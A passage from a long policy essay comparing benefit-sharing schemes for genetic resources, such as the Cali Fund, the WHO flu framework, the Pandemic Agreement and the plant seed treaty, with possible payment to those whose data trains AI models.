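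The fund's designers had said it might raise $1 billion a year. The economist Makowska Curran (2026) reached a similar figure from the accounts of 21,690 eligible companies in 100 countries. She estimates that full participation would raise $3.6 billion a year, an average of about $166,000 per company, and that what she considers realistic voluntary uptake would raise about $0.9 billion. The lower estimate depends on how much each sector uses genetic data, how exposed its companies are to bad publicity, and how willing they are to join voluntary schemes. LSE, summarizing her findings, warns that early uptake is likely to be slow. Even so, the fund raised less than a hundred-thousandth of what she expects in a single year during its first twenty months, which should lower confidence in her assumption about voluntary uptake but doesn't affect her estimate for full participation.

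Companies have several reasons for not paying into the fund. Juliette Landry, of the Paris think tank IDDRI, told AFP that a company may ask why it should contribute when its competitors don't. Others want safeguards on how the fund spends its money, or assurance that national authorities will accept its certificates. Guilherme Cintra, of the main international association of drug manufacturers, objected that the mechanism overlaps with existing law and rests on inaccurate assumptions about how companies use sequence data to discover medicines. The worry about paying twice is reasonable, given how little the certificate guarantees, but it doesn't explain why companies have paid almost nothing so far.

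### What governments decided in Yerevan

Under decision 16/2, governments were supposed to settle the thresholds, the rates and the formula for distributing the money at their next conference, in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. Agreement on sequence data looked uncertain until the end of the talks. Carbon Brief's *Cropped 4 November 2026* (2026) reports that the final decision "reaffirms" the indicative rates and leaves most of the work on the Cali Fund to negotiations before the following conference, which will take place in Quito, Ecuador, in 2028 (Carbon Brief, *COP17*, 2026).

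The conference president's draft, also called *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, shows in more detail what was under negotiation. It provided for a working group to develop the mechanism and make recommendations for Quito. It also postponed discussion of a study on contribution rates that governments had commissioned in Cali, and it invited views on what "direct and indirect use" of sequence data means. Until governments define that phrase, a company can dispute whether it is among those expected to contribute. The draft also supported issuing annual certificates on a transitional basis to attract contributions.

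The draft also contained an interim formula for paying money out before Quito, but only if the fund first reached $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had received. Half the money would go to developing countries and countries in economic transition. Of that half, 20% would be shared equally, 10% would favour poorer countries, and 70% would follow an index of each country's importance for biodiversity. The other half would go to indigenous peoples and local communities, with a tenth reserved for those in developed countries.

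The formula does not depend on whose sequences companies used. Decision 16/2 had listed the geographical origin of the sequences as one possible criterion, while noting that the records are often incomplete. Under the interim formula, a country with rich forests and no genomes in GenBank would receive more than a country with many genomes and little surviving wildlife, if their incomes were the same. This makes sense as a way to fund conservation, but it is an odd way to pay contributors, because companies are charged for using particular people's resources and the money is then distributed without regard to who those people were.

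### Models trained on genomes

AI has made tracing even harder. Evo 2, a model from the non-profit Arc Institute and the chip company Nvidia, learns from DNA much as a language model learns from prose, by predicting the next letter. Jim Thomas reports in *Large Looting Models* that Evo 2's training data contained 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from more than 100,000 species. Users can prompt the model for new sequences, and researchers have used it to design working viruses that kill bacteria. Drug companies can use such models without downloading the sequences used to train them.

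AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, which helps researchers find molecules that might bind to it. Thomas writes that Google first released AlphaFold openly and later made it proprietary, and that a separate company, Isomorphic Labs, works with drug manufacturers to develop medicines. He found no sign that the developers of Evo 2 or AlphaFold had sought consent from the communities where the organisms came from.

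Thomas writes as a campaigner and calls all this "biopiracy". The word fits badly where the database allowed anyone to use the sequences, although somebody may have wronged the provider earlier by uploading them without permission. Evo 2's makers also benefit differently from AlphaFold's. Thomas notes that Evo 2 is presented as open source, so much of the commercial gain may go to companies that build products with it. Those companies could owe a contribution under decision 16/2 if governments define them as indirect users.

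He also cites a rough calculation that six of the largest AI companies would have owed a total of $1.5 billion to $3.74 billion for 2024. He names Nvidia, Microsoft, Salesforce, Amazon and Alibaba, but not the sixth. The range probably reflects the two rates, since $1.5 billion is 0.1% of $1.5 trillion in revenue and $3.74 billion is 1% of $374 billion in profit. If so, Amazon would pay on its retail sales as well as on anything it does with genomes. The upper figure for six companies is higher than Makowska Curran's estimate for all 21,690, so the two calculations must differ in which companies they count or which rate they apply. Thomas correctly adds that none of the six paid, but governments adopted the decision only in November 2024 and the fund opened the following year.

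Basecamp Research, a British company, built its own genetic database, largely through direct agreements with communities, national parks and environmental agencies, and trains its own model on it. It pays communities to collect samples and teaches them DNA sequencing. If Basecamp profits from a product, a small share is supposed to go to the community that provided the relevant material. The arrangement applies the Nagoya Protocol's bilateral method to AI.

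Thomas has three objections to Basecamp's arrangement. First, the payments for samples are wages for collecting them, and the training Basecamp provides mostly supplies it with the workers it needs. Second, the royalties depend on Basecamp's own account of which training data led to which product, which outsiders can't check because the model is private. Third, investors already value the company for the size of its database, but communities get no share of that value and must wait for royalties from a profitable product that may never arrive. The San waited for hoodia royalties that never came, which supports the last objection. A share in the company, or a larger payment at the time of sampling, would avoid both the wait and the need to trace products back to training data.

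It is unclear whether Basecamp has paid into the Cali Fund. Thomas writes that it has paid a small amount, but AFP did not name it among the three companies that had paid by October 2026. It could be one of the two that had pledged money.

### Whether a fund can replace the power to refuse

Thomas's main complaint about the Cali Fund is more about power than money. Under the Nagoya system, as he describes it, a company had to reach an agreement with a particular community. Now the company can use a digital copy and choose whether to pay into a general fund. He sees this as a step backwards because communities lose the "bargaining power" that came from being able to refuse.

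The power to refuse use of sequences that are already public was gone before the fund existed. Guinea couldn't refuse Regeneron, because the sequence was already on GenBank. Decision 16/2 also doesn't force anyone to publish a new sequence. A community can still refuse to provide a sample, or insist on a contract that keeps the data private, if its national law gives it that right. Many communities don't have that right, but they didn't have it under the old system either.

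Thomas's argument is stronger for communities that can prove what they contributed. Suppose a company finds a valuable enzyme in a single microbe from a hot spring that one community has long protected, and the sequence is in a public database. The company pays 0.1% of its revenue to the fund and receives its certificate. The community may be able to show that its spring was the only source, but under the mechanism it has no further claim to money from that company. It might receive something from the fund, but only as one community among thousands. It would also have no occasion to negotiate a public acknowledgement like the one the San obtained from the CSIR.

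The case for pooling is strongest where no such proof exists. If a product draws on thousands of sequences from places nobody recorded, a right to negotiate is useless to the people who supplied them, because nobody knows who they are. A fund can still pay them something. It also shares the gains from lucky finds. Under bilateral sharing, one community gets a contract because a company happened to find its microbe useful, while a neighbour that protected the same kind of forest gets nothing. Bagley also argues that pooling lets the databases stay open, which scientists in poor countries need too.

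So far the fund has raised less than the contracts it was meant to improve on. Countries reported receiving around $6 million a year under the Nagoya Protocol, while the fund received $7,085 in its first twenty months. That comparison is better evidence about voluntary payment than about pooling, because companies that sign a Nagoya contract are bound by it, and nobody has yet tried a pooled fund for sequence data with compulsory contributions. Landry thinks the small receipts aren't enough to judge the mechanism either way, and that the outcome depends on whether governments create the right conditions for companies to pay.

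Contracts also have a drawback for other researchers. Basecamp can offer royalties partly because its data are private. If every community made the same kind of agreement, each would keep its power to refuse, but a scientist in Guinea who wanted to compare an unfamiliar virus with others might not have access to much of the data.

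## Can benefits be shared as access to the product?

The Cali Fund is meant to pay out money, as the San's contracts promised to do. Money is less useful when the product is scarce. Early in a pandemic, a government may have the money to buy vaccines and still get none, because richer countries have already ordered every dose. Providers then have a reason to ask for the product instead. Countries that share dangerous viruses have asked for part of the vaccine supply, and a treaty on crop seeds excuses plant breeders from paying if they let others breed from their new varieties.

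### Indonesia withholds its flu viruses

For decades, countries sent flu virus samples to a laboratory network run by the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency. The network tracked how the viruses were changing, and vaccine manufacturers could get the samples free, though no treaty required any of this.

In 2006 the flu strain that most worried experts was H5N1, a bird flu that sometimes infects people. Indonesia had seen more human deaths from it than any other country, according to CIDRAP News' *System for global pandemic vaccine development challenged* (2007). At the end of 2006, Indonesia stopped sending samples to the WHO. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) traces the decision to reports that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from a strain Indonesia had given to the WHO. The WHO also acknowledged that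 others had sought patents on modified versions of shared viruses without the supplying countries' consent. Indonesia complained that poor countries provided viruses for free, and companies in rich countries turned them into patented products that the poor countries couldn't afford.

In March 2007 the Indonesian health minister said the country would share nothing "without a change in the rules". Indonesia wanted a legally binding guarantee that nobody would use its samples to make vaccines it could not afford, according to CIDRAP News' *Indonesia wants legal pact on sharing H5N1 samples* (2007). It also planned to give the samples to a drug company, which would develop a vaccine for Indonesia, according to Fidler's *Indonesia's Decision to Withhold Influenza Virus Samples from the World Health Organization* (2007). This bilateral deal would have done nothing for a poor country with no H5N1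 samples to offer.

Indonesia borrowed the principle of national sovereignty from the Convention on Biological Diversity for its legal argument. Fidler finds the claim plausible, since no rule in force at the time obliged Indonesia to share its H5N1 samples. But he thinks the Convention is a bad fit, because it was meant to protect resources that people had looked after and learned to use, whereas H5N1 had spread to Indonesia and everyone wanted to get rid of it. The samples' value came partly from the people who collected them from patients, but Indonesia had not cultivated the virus as a farmer cultivates a crop.

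The United States replied that the revised International Health Regulations, a treaty on controlling the spread of disease, required every country to share samples without preconditions. The Regulations took effect in June 2007 and oblige countries to give the WHO "public health information". The stronger reading seems to be that this doesn't include virus samples, because a sample isn't information. The Regulations mention "biological substances" separately in another article, and the negotiators had dropped a draft clause that would have required countries to hand over samples after a suspected deliberate release. The argument that the duty must include samples is that nobody can track a virus properly without them.

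Indonesian officials later gave a further reason, summarised in CIDRAP News' *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses* (2008). In March 2005 the WHO had stated that its reference laboratories should not pass specimens to other organisations without the supplying country's permission, and the officials said that laboratories had broken this rule. If they were right, Indonesia had a grievance that didn't depend on anyone owning a virus, because the recipients had ignored the terms on which it supplied the samples.

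The refusal put other countries at risk, because experts could no longer follow the virus where it was killing the most people, but it also got results. In May 2007 the WHO's member states asked its director-general to set up a vaccine stockpile and propose ways to distribute pandemic vaccines fairly and at affordable prices. Experts had already warned about the shortage of vaccines for poor countries, but Fidler credits Indonesia's use of its samples as leverage with changing the politics. Indonesia agreed that same month to start sharing again, though somewhat half-heartedly. By August it had sent three specimens, according to WATTAgNet's *Indonesia criticised for not sharing H5N1 samples* (2007), and the samples that reached a laboratory in Japan in May contained no live virus.

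### What flu vaccine makers agreed to

After four more years, the WHO's members unanimously adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. According to the WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework*, manufacturers of flu vaccines, drugs and tests contribute cash every year in return for using the WHO's laboratory network, and the money pays for pandemic preparedness and response. Companies also sign contracts that secure products for the WHO in a future pandemic.

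WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports $350 million in cash collected so far and more than 100 contracts. Together the contracts secure about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, up to 5 million courses of antiviral drugs and 250,000 diagnostic kits. The cash averages about $23 million a year over the fifteen years. That is nearly four times what countries reported receiving each year under the whole Nagoya Protocol, even though it comes only from the makers of products for a single disease.

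The vaccine share is harder to value. It addresses Indonesia's complaint, because the WHO would have a legal claim to doses when they were scarce and wouldn't have to outbid anyone. But 11% isn't much when developing countries have more than four fifths of the world's people. The contracts also cover vaccines that don't exist yet. In a pandemic, a government might forbid local factories to export doses until its own citizens had been vaccinated, whatever the manufacturer had signed.

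The Framework covers only influenza, so it gave nobody a claim to COVID-19 vaccines. Developing countries were cut off from vaccines, tests and treatments at the start of that pandemic, according to The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper. When negotiations began on a wider agreement, they did not want to hand over pathogens and data only to be cut off again.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

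The WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. Article 12 of the text that the WHO put before them creates a system for sharing pathogens that could cause a pandemic, their genetic sequences, and the resulting benefits "on an equal footing". In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer is to give the WHO rapid access to vaccines, treatments and tests for the pathogen responsible, with a target of 20% of its production in real time. The manufacturer must donate at least 10% of its production and reserve the rest of the 20% for the WHO at affordable prices.

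A company that makes 100 million doses of vaccine a month would aim to supply the WHO with 20 million of them, including at least 10 million free. "Real time" means the WHO would receive its share as the doses left the factory, without waiting for the company to fill earlier orders. A fixed share like this was one of the developing countries' main demands, according to the *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025).

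The WHO would distribute the doses by health risk and need, with particular attention to developing countries. The country that supplied the virus would get no special share. The draft formula for the Cali Fund also ignored who had provided the resource, but ignoring the provider is easier to defend in a pandemic, because a dose does the most good where the danger is greatest.

A country that receives doses still depends on the company that makes them. Article 12 therefore also lists licences for manufacturers in developing countries and transfers of know-how "as mutually agreed", but only as options for the contracts. Receiving doses is like using an AI company's service, while receiving the means to make them is like getting a copy of the weights. Governments found sharing technology harder to accept than sharing doses. The *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* reports that they had settled the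 manufacturers' share of doses when technology transfer was still holding up the whole agreement, with some countries insisting that it be strictly voluntary.

No manufacturer owes anything under Article 12 yet, because the article leaves the working rules, including the definition of a "participating manufacturer", to an annex that governments have not finished. They missed the original deadline, which Gript, an Irish news site, gave as May 2026. In November they recommitted to having the annex ready for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

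The delay comes largely from each side wanting to know what it will get before it promises anything. Ramakrishnan (2026) describes the September talks in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*. Many governments, particularly in developed countries, want countries to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential, and then to share samples and sequences on request. The European Union worries that a country might find such a pathogen and keep quiet because it posed no immediate danger. Under this model, countries have a duty to share first, and the guaranteed share of products follows if there is a pandemic.

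Many developing countries want pathogen sharing and benefits to be tied together much earlier. They would assess the risk themselves before notifying anyone, since a new virus from a remote cave may not threaten people. They also want users to sign contracts in return for access, and benefits to begin with outbreaks and international emergencies that fall short of a pandemic. One delegate told Ramakrishnan that as long as developed countries objected to this, "we will not be able to take obligations" to share pathogens. Ramakrishnan writes for the Third World Network, which campaigns on the developing countries' side, and his delegates are anonymous, so his account may make developed countries look more grudging than they are. The disagreement about timing is still real. If benefits began only with a pandemic, a country that reported ten outbreaks might never receive a guaranteed dose, because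 most outbreaks never become pandemics.

After two weeks of negotiations in November on the WHO pandemic agreement, Brazil's ambassador reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026).

### Seeds that others may breed from

Plant breeders depend on each other's work even more than drug companies do, because every new variety comes from crossing older ones. In the decades after the Second World War, international research centres gave improved seeds away, and the resulting rise in harvests became known as the Green Revolution. Rourke, Halabi and colleagues, in *The Nagoya Protocol and the Legal Structure of Global Biogenomic Research*, cite an estimate that without these centres and their national partners, developing countries would have produced almost 20% less food, and world food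 and feed prices would have been 35% to 65% higher. The new varieties had drawbacks, including heavier use of fertiliser and pesticide and more pressure on small farms, but access to the seeds probably did the poor more good than any royalty would have.

Governments tried to preserve this kind of exchange in the International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, adopted in 2001, which now has 155 members. Members put 35 groups of crops and 29 forage plants into a common pool, called the multilateral system, instead of negotiating over each sample. A breeder anywhere can obtain seeds from the pool by accepting a standard contract. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–29 November 2025* (2025) sets out the payment terms, which depend on what the breeder does with the resulting plants.

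Say a company takes a fungus-resistant wheat from the pool, crosses it with its own wheat, and sells $10 million of the new seed a year. If it stops others from using the new variety for research and breeding, for example with a patent, it owes 0.77% of those sales, or $77,000. If it leaves the variety available for research and breeding, it owes nothing, and it can still charge farmers for the seed. Under the treaty, the improved variety in effect counts as the return, because other breeders can build on it.

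The company can instead choose to pay 0.5% of its sales of all varieties of that crop, regardless of whether they contain material from the pool or are open to others. If it sells $40 million of wheat seed, it pays $200,000. This option is cheaper only if restricted varieties with material from the pool make up more than about 65% of the company's sales of the crop, but it saves having to work out which varieties those are. Under either option, the company pays on sales of seed, not food. The definition of a product in a contract text from the Council of the EU excludes commodities and anything used for food, feed and processing, so a baker owes nothing on bread.

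The payments go into a Benefit-sharing Fund for projects that conserve and develop crops. Its latest round gave $11 million to 28 projects, but very little of the fund's income comes from breeders. At the members' meeting in Lima in November 2025, Spain pointed out on behalf of European governments that only 2% of contributions were mandatory payments by users. At that rate, users would have supplied about $220,000 of the latest round. Companies made no voluntary contributions in 2024 or 2025, and delegates agreed to delete a paragraph of their resolution that recorded this.

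Low receipts are ambiguous here in a way they aren't for the Cali Fund. Breeders may pay nothing because they leave their varieties open, in which case the treaty is working as intended and other breeders benefit. But they may also pay nothing because they get their seeds elsewhere or work from sequence data, and then providers get neither money nor new varieties. The amount of money alone can't show which is more common. Either way, the lack of payments has led developing countries and the farmers who offered their seeds to lose trust in the system, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

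Twelve years of talks on reform ended in Lima without agreement. Most governments favoured a subscription, under which a company would pay regularly for access to the whole pool, but some developed countries wanted companies to keep the option of paying only for particular seeds. According to Down To Earth's *Ground prepared for important discussions but no final agreement yet*, some companies also wanted to leave maize and soy out of their subscriptions, although these are among the most valuable crops. Regions proposed rates that in some cases differed tenfold. Developing countries wanted compulsory payments for the use of sequence data, while some developed countries replied that the treaty didn't cover such data.

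Developed countries also wanted to add more crops to the pool, which they said would attract more users and therefore more money. Developing countries had seen little money from the crops already in it and were reluctant to offer more. On the last evening, the chairman produced a compromise that was only in English and left the payment rates blank. Many developing countries refused to adopt a legal text they had barely had time to read. The next chance to decide is the following meeting, at least two years after Lima. Down To Earth's *Access and Benefit Sharing talks in Lima end* called the failure a "reprieve" for countries rich in biodiversity.

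### The seed rule applied to AI models

Much like the breeder, an AI developer makes something new from a common stock of material, then either lets others build on it or prevents them. Under a rule like the plant treaty's, a developer that trained on the shared record would pay a percentage of its sales if it kept its weights closed. At 0.77%, it would owe $77 million on $10 billion in yearly sales. It would owe nothing if it released the weights for others to study and adapt, and it could still sell a service based on them.

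The comparison holds even though open-weight models often come without the data and code needed to rebuild them. A breeder only needs to be able to cross a rival's wheat with something else, not rebuild it, and altering a model's weights is roughly similar. A licence that let people use a model but forbade them to develop it further would disqualify the model under the seed rule.

Openness also benefits contributors less than it seems to. Open seeds mainly help other breeders, just as open weights mainly help people with the computers to run them. Releasing the weights of the most capable models could also be dangerous, unlike releasing wheat seeds. The seed rule handles this fairly well, because a developer that kept its weights closed for safety would pay the same percentage as one that did so for profit. Contributors would therefore get something even when there was a good reason to refuse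 them access.

### Did providers succeed because they could refuse?

Indonesia's case suggests that claims to benefits succeed when the provider can withhold something the user needs. Its complaint was already old when it stopped sending virus samples, yet within months the whole WHO membership was asking for a fairer system. Guinea had nothing left to withhold because the genetic sequence of its Ebola virus was already on GenBank, and it got no enforceable promise from Regeneron.

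But holding something useful wasn't enough by itself. Flu viruses keep changing, so experts and manufacturers always need new samples. Rich countries also feared for their own populations. And because the WHO ran the laboratory network, it could ask every manufacturer that used the network for a contribution. Otherwise, each country with an interesting virus would have had to find and bargain with companies on its own, as Indonesia tried to do.

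The plant treaty is a useful test, because seeds from its pool also come only with a contract, and the contracts have brought in very little money. Treaty members have promised to make the listed crops available on standard terms, so they can't hold out for a better offer. Breeders may have other sources, and they can avoid the charge by leaving their varieties open. In Lima, developing countries could still withhold only their consent to adding more crops. They withheld it, but refusal only brings about a deal if the other side would rather pay than do without. The result was no new crops in the pool and no new money in the fund.

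Bargaining power is also a poor guide to who deserves to benefit. A poor country with no dangerous viruses needs vaccines as much as Indonesia did but has nothing to trade for them. The flu framework and the Pandemic Agreement partly correct for this by pooling the products, so that the leverage of countries with outbreaks helps the others as well. But that leverage comes from making everyone less safe. In 2007, according to a press report that Fidler quotes, many people feared that countries would start weighing what they could gain before helping to stop a new disease. The delegate who spoke to Ramakrishnan in 2026 was doing more or less that, which is understandable after COVID-19.

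## How far does the comparison with training data hold?

Indonesia could stop sending its flu viruses, and the San could point to the book that recorded what they knew about hoodia. Most people whose writing was used to train an AI model can neither withhold it nor point to a record of what they contributed. Developers might still owe them something, because the treaties cover several kinds of material, and ordinary text resembles some of those kinds much more than others.

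### Four kinds of material

The table gives the typical case for each kind of material.

| | Genetic samples | Published sequence data | Traditional knowledge | General training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a recognised provider? | Yes, a state and sometimes a community | A country of origin, though often nobody recorded it | Often a people, sometimes several | Copyright holders for some of it, nobody for the rest |
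| Can anyone refuse? | Yes, before the sample leaves | Only before someone uploads it | Only before someone publishes it | Some publishers can, for future training |
| Can users trace the source? | Usually, through permits | Sometimes, but rarely from a finished product | Sometimes | Often to a web page, rarely from a model's answer |
| Was it already public? | Usually not | Yes | Often, through outsiders' books | Mostly |
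| Does keeping it up cost the provider something? | Yes, such as leaving a forest uncut | The data no, the habitat yes | Yes, teaching and practising it | Yes for newspapers and encyclopedias, no for old posts |
| Is there a history of wrongful taking? | Yes, much of it colonial | Sometimes, in how people got the samples | Yes | Mostly not, apart from pirated books |

Bilateral sharing can't work for most training text because a contract needs someone to sign it. Book authors and newspapers can negotiate because copyright law recognises them, but the people who answered strangers' questions on forums have nobody to negotiate for them. A tax or a pooled fund could still work, since neither needs a signatory.

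Losing the power to refuse weakens a provider's bargaining position, but not necessarily the moral claim. A ghostwriter who hands over her manuscript before agreeing a fee can no longer hold out for a good price, but the publisher owes her something. The difficulty of tracing individual contributions is a more serious problem. The San could show that the research on hoodia began with their knowledge, but someone who wrote forty restaurant reviews can't show that any model would be worse without them, so her claim is plausible only as part of a collective one.

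Paying a country for its plants can give it a reason to leave a forest standing, whereas *Pride and Prejudice* will survive whether or not anyone pays for it. The incentive argument therefore supports claims by those who keep adding to the record at some cost, such as newspapers, but not by everyone who has posted a comment. The redress argument covers even fewer people. Part of the San's claim comes from a history of outsiders taking plants and knowledge from colonised peoples, which began long before anyone wrote a treaty about it. A columnist in London may have a complaint about copyright, but she has no comparable history with AI developers.

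Publication may be the most important difference between a text and a wild plant. People usually publish because they want others to read and learn from what they wrote, and developers can fairly take that as permission for some uses. A shrub growing in a forest implies no such permission. But publication can't settle the question alone, because genetic sequence data and much traditional knowledge are public too, and governments have asked for payment for both.

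### Do the treaties reward contribution or control?

Critics of the comparison can object that the treaties rest on state sovereignty, meaning a government's control of its own territory. A writer has no such control over her sentences once they are online, so on this view the treaties are no precedent for paying people for their contributions.

The objection is correct for wild plants. Suppose a shrub grows in two neighbouring countries, but villagers have looked after it for centuries in only one of them. Both governments have the same right to demand consent and terms, so contribution makes no difference to what a state can ask for.

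Governments agreed that large users of genetic sequence data should pay into the Cali Fund, even though the data is public and hard to trace. They evidently thought that a resource with those features could still carry a duty to share. These are also the two main features of training text, so the same may be true of it.

The Cali Fund shows that governments can design a sharing scheme for public, mixed material, but it is poor evidence that contributing to such material gives anyone a claim. Governments were trying to keep the value of a claim they already had over physical samples, and might not have negotiated without that claim. The fund's draft formula also doesn't depend on who supplied the sequences.

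Some national laws on traditional knowledge are better evidence. Morgera (2015), in *Study on experiences gained with the development and implementation*, describes a 2002 Peruvian law covering indigenous peoples' collective knowledge that entered the public domain within the previous 20 years. When someone sells products developed from this knowledge, a percentage of gross sales goes to a fund for indigenous peoples. Under a Brazilian rule, users of traditional knowledge of unidentified origin are expected to share 1% of their annual profits from the resulting products with the environment ministry, unless their industry has its own agreement.

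In both laws, the duty to pay arises because a community developed the knowledge. States passed these laws, but that doesn't mean the duty rests on national sovereignty, just as a novelist's royalties don't rest on sovereignty because states pass copyright laws. So the objection fails for traditional knowledge, though it succeeds for wild plants.

Peru's 20-year limit is a compromise between a claim that ends on publication and one that never ends. A similar rule for AI would cover text published since 2006, which is a large part of the web, and would exclude older work such as Austen's novels. Twenty years is an arbitrary number, but so is the length of copyright. In India, when nobody can identify the beneficiaries, the money goes to conservation and to the livelihoods of people living where the biological resource came from, according to Morgera. Text usually has no such place of origin,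 although a minority language comes close to being one.

### The Human Genome Organisation's 1 to 3%

Human genetic research is a closer comparison in two ways. The contributors are people, so their claim doesn't depend on a state's control of territory. There can also be very many of them. Researchers looking for the genes behind heart disease may need thousands of samples, and losing any one would make almost no difference.

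In April 2000, the ethics committee of the Human Genome Organisation (HUGO), an international association of geneticists, issued its *Statement on Benefit Sharing*. Industry was by then spending more on genetic research than governments were. The committee recommended that profit-making companies give a percentage of their annual net profit, "e.g., 1-3%", to health care infrastructure or humanitarian work. It also wanted researchers to discuss benefits with communities beforehand, and to give every participant at least thanks and information about the results.

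Part of the committee's reasoning was "compensatory justice", meaning recompense for what a person or group contributed. The committee thought this applied best to a small group with a rare gene. If research on that gene ended up helping people with a different disorder, justice might require recognising the group. Even then, the committee suggested that benefits could go to all the group's members, including those who had given no sample, because rewarding only the participants might divide the group.

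A contribution claim was harder to make for common diseases. People with high blood pressure may not think of themselves as a community or agree on what counts as a benefit. The committee relied more on the idea that the human genome as a whole is the common heritage of humanity, and on the inequality between rich and poor nations. It therefore recommended that all humanity share in the benefits, whether or not they had taken part in the research.

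This reasoning applies only partly to text. A claim based on work is stronger for text than for genes, because writers made what they wrote and nobody made their own genome. On the other hand, research participants agreed to help with research, while few people who wrote on the web had agreed to help train AI. The committee also opposed financial gain from taking part in genetic research and said that benefits shouldn't induce people to join. That worry is sensible for blood samples but makes little sense for articles, since journalists already write them for money.

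In *Genetic Benefit Sharing*, an editorial defending the figure, the committee answered the objection that companies already pay tax. It argued that everyone has a civic duty to pay tax, so paying it can't discharge a special obligation. AI companies could raise the same objection as the drug companies, and the same answer would apply. But the committee also said that companies involved in human health have special moral obligations, and a company that sells a coding assistant could say that this doesn't apply to it.

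The proposal had no legal force, as a news report in the Canadian medical journal CMAJ noted at the time. The editorial gave the example of Newfound Genomics, a Canadian company that devoted 1% of its net profits to a charitable trust. Five years later, the philosopher Ruth Chadwick, who had co-chaired the committee, thought the statement was best known for its percentage. Her paper *HUGO Ethics Committee* (2005) added that the committee went further in 2002 and declared databases of human genomes to be global public goods. The percentage remained a recommendation, and anyone proposing a percentage for AI would have the same difficulty making companies pay. If it were a share of profits, like the Cali Fund's profit-based rate, a developer with enormous sales but no profit would owe nothing.

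### Models trained on brain recordings

The same question has arisen for AI models that learn from brain activity. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* explains that developers hide part of a brain recording and train the model to predict the missing part. The model can then be adapted to other tasks, such as detecting seizures. One person's recordings aren't enough to build such a model, but pooling recordings from tens of thousands of people can lead to valuable products.

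Contributors of brain data have even less legal protection than most writers. Copyright doesn't cover the recordings, because they aren't expressive works. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), a court also denied patients property rights in their tissue, even when it led to lucrative products. The paper's reply that it "simply cannot be the case" that contributors have no claim at all mostly restates the conclusion.

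Its account of how researchers recruited participants supports a better argument. Public grants, health systems or charities paid for many of the datasets, and the recruitment material typically told participants that they would be helping science or improving care. A company that builds a closed commercial product from their recordings benefits from help they gave for another purpose. Wikipedia's editors can make a similar complaint, but someone who posted a joke on a social network can't, since nobody told her the post would serve the public good.

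The paper opposes making individual payment the default, because paying individuals might mean treating people's bodies and medical histories as sources of income, and might pressure marginalised people to sell recordings they would otherwise keep private. It recommends collective arrangements instead, in which developers state in auditable terms what they will return to the communities and institutions that the data came from. For example, it suggests subsidised prices in places with few resources. Like the HUGO committee, the paper recommends benefits for groups, but it doesn't name a percentage.

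It also separates fair payment from respect, which includes having a say in how others use the data. Communities that hold traditional knowledge often complain of a lack of respect, and money can't settle that complaint.

### Publicly available but not free to use

The Library of Congress holds wax cylinder recordings, made in 1890, of members of the Passamaquoddy, a people of northeastern North America. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, reports that the recordings carry digital labels stating the community's conditions for access and use. The labels aren't legally enforceable, but institutions and researchers can learn from them what the community wants.

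In everyday life, too, people distinguish between getting hold of something and being free to use it. A visitor to an open church may listen to the choir, but she isn't entitled to sell a recording. Traditional knowledge often became public because an outsider wrote it down, so publication is particularly weak evidence that the community agreed. Ruckstuhl, who writes about Māori data, uses the term *datum nullius* for the assumption that data belong to no one. The term is modelled on *terra nullius*, the doctrine that treated indigenous people's land as ownerless and open to settlers.

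Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that builds language technology, raised this issue about Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, note that OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. The programmer Willison (2023), in *8th February 2023*, quotes their main questions, including who had given the developers the right to make something new from indigenous data and then release it openly. OpenAI would have owed nothing under a rule like the plant treaty's, because it had released Whisper for anyone to build on. But releasing it openly didn't resolve their complaint, which was about who had the authority to decide.

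The CARE principles are the best-known attempt to say who should have it. Indigenous scholars and their allies drafted them at a workshop in Botswana in 2018, partly in response to the open data movement's FAIR principles, which aim to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Carroll, Garba and colleagues (2020), in *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, set out the four parts:

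- Collective benefit: indigenous peoples should be able to use the data and gain from it.
- Authority to control: they should decide the rules for the data, including data that others hold.
- Responsibility: users should build respectful relationships with the people the data come from, and help them develop their own skills.
- Ethics: indigenous peoples should judge the harms and benefits by their own values.

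The principles are not binding by themselves. They draw on the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which affirms a right to control traditional knowledge, oral traditions and literature. Carroll and colleagues define indigenous data to include what governments and other outsiders have collected about indigenous peoples and their lands. A people may have contributed nothing to a satellite survey of its territory except by living there, so its claim to a say over the survey rests on self-determination. The general public can't use that argument to claim a share of a chatbot's profits.

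### How Te Hiku Media licenses Māori speech

Te Hiku Media belongs to five iwi, or tribes, in the far north of New Zealand. It began as a radio station in 1990 and built up thousands of hours of recordings, many of elders who grew up speaking Māori. Transcribing these by hand was slow, so from 2018 Te Hiku developed its own speech recognition. The system is 92% accurate for Māori and 82% for speech mixing Māori and English, according to Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026).

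Te Hiku releases its work under a Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship. Its own account, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), explains that it considers itself the guardian of the recordings, not their owner, and that any benefit from the data should go back to its source. Te Hiku recognises the value of open source software, but argues that most indigenous people lack the resources to profit from it. It says that by simply giving their data away, "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally".

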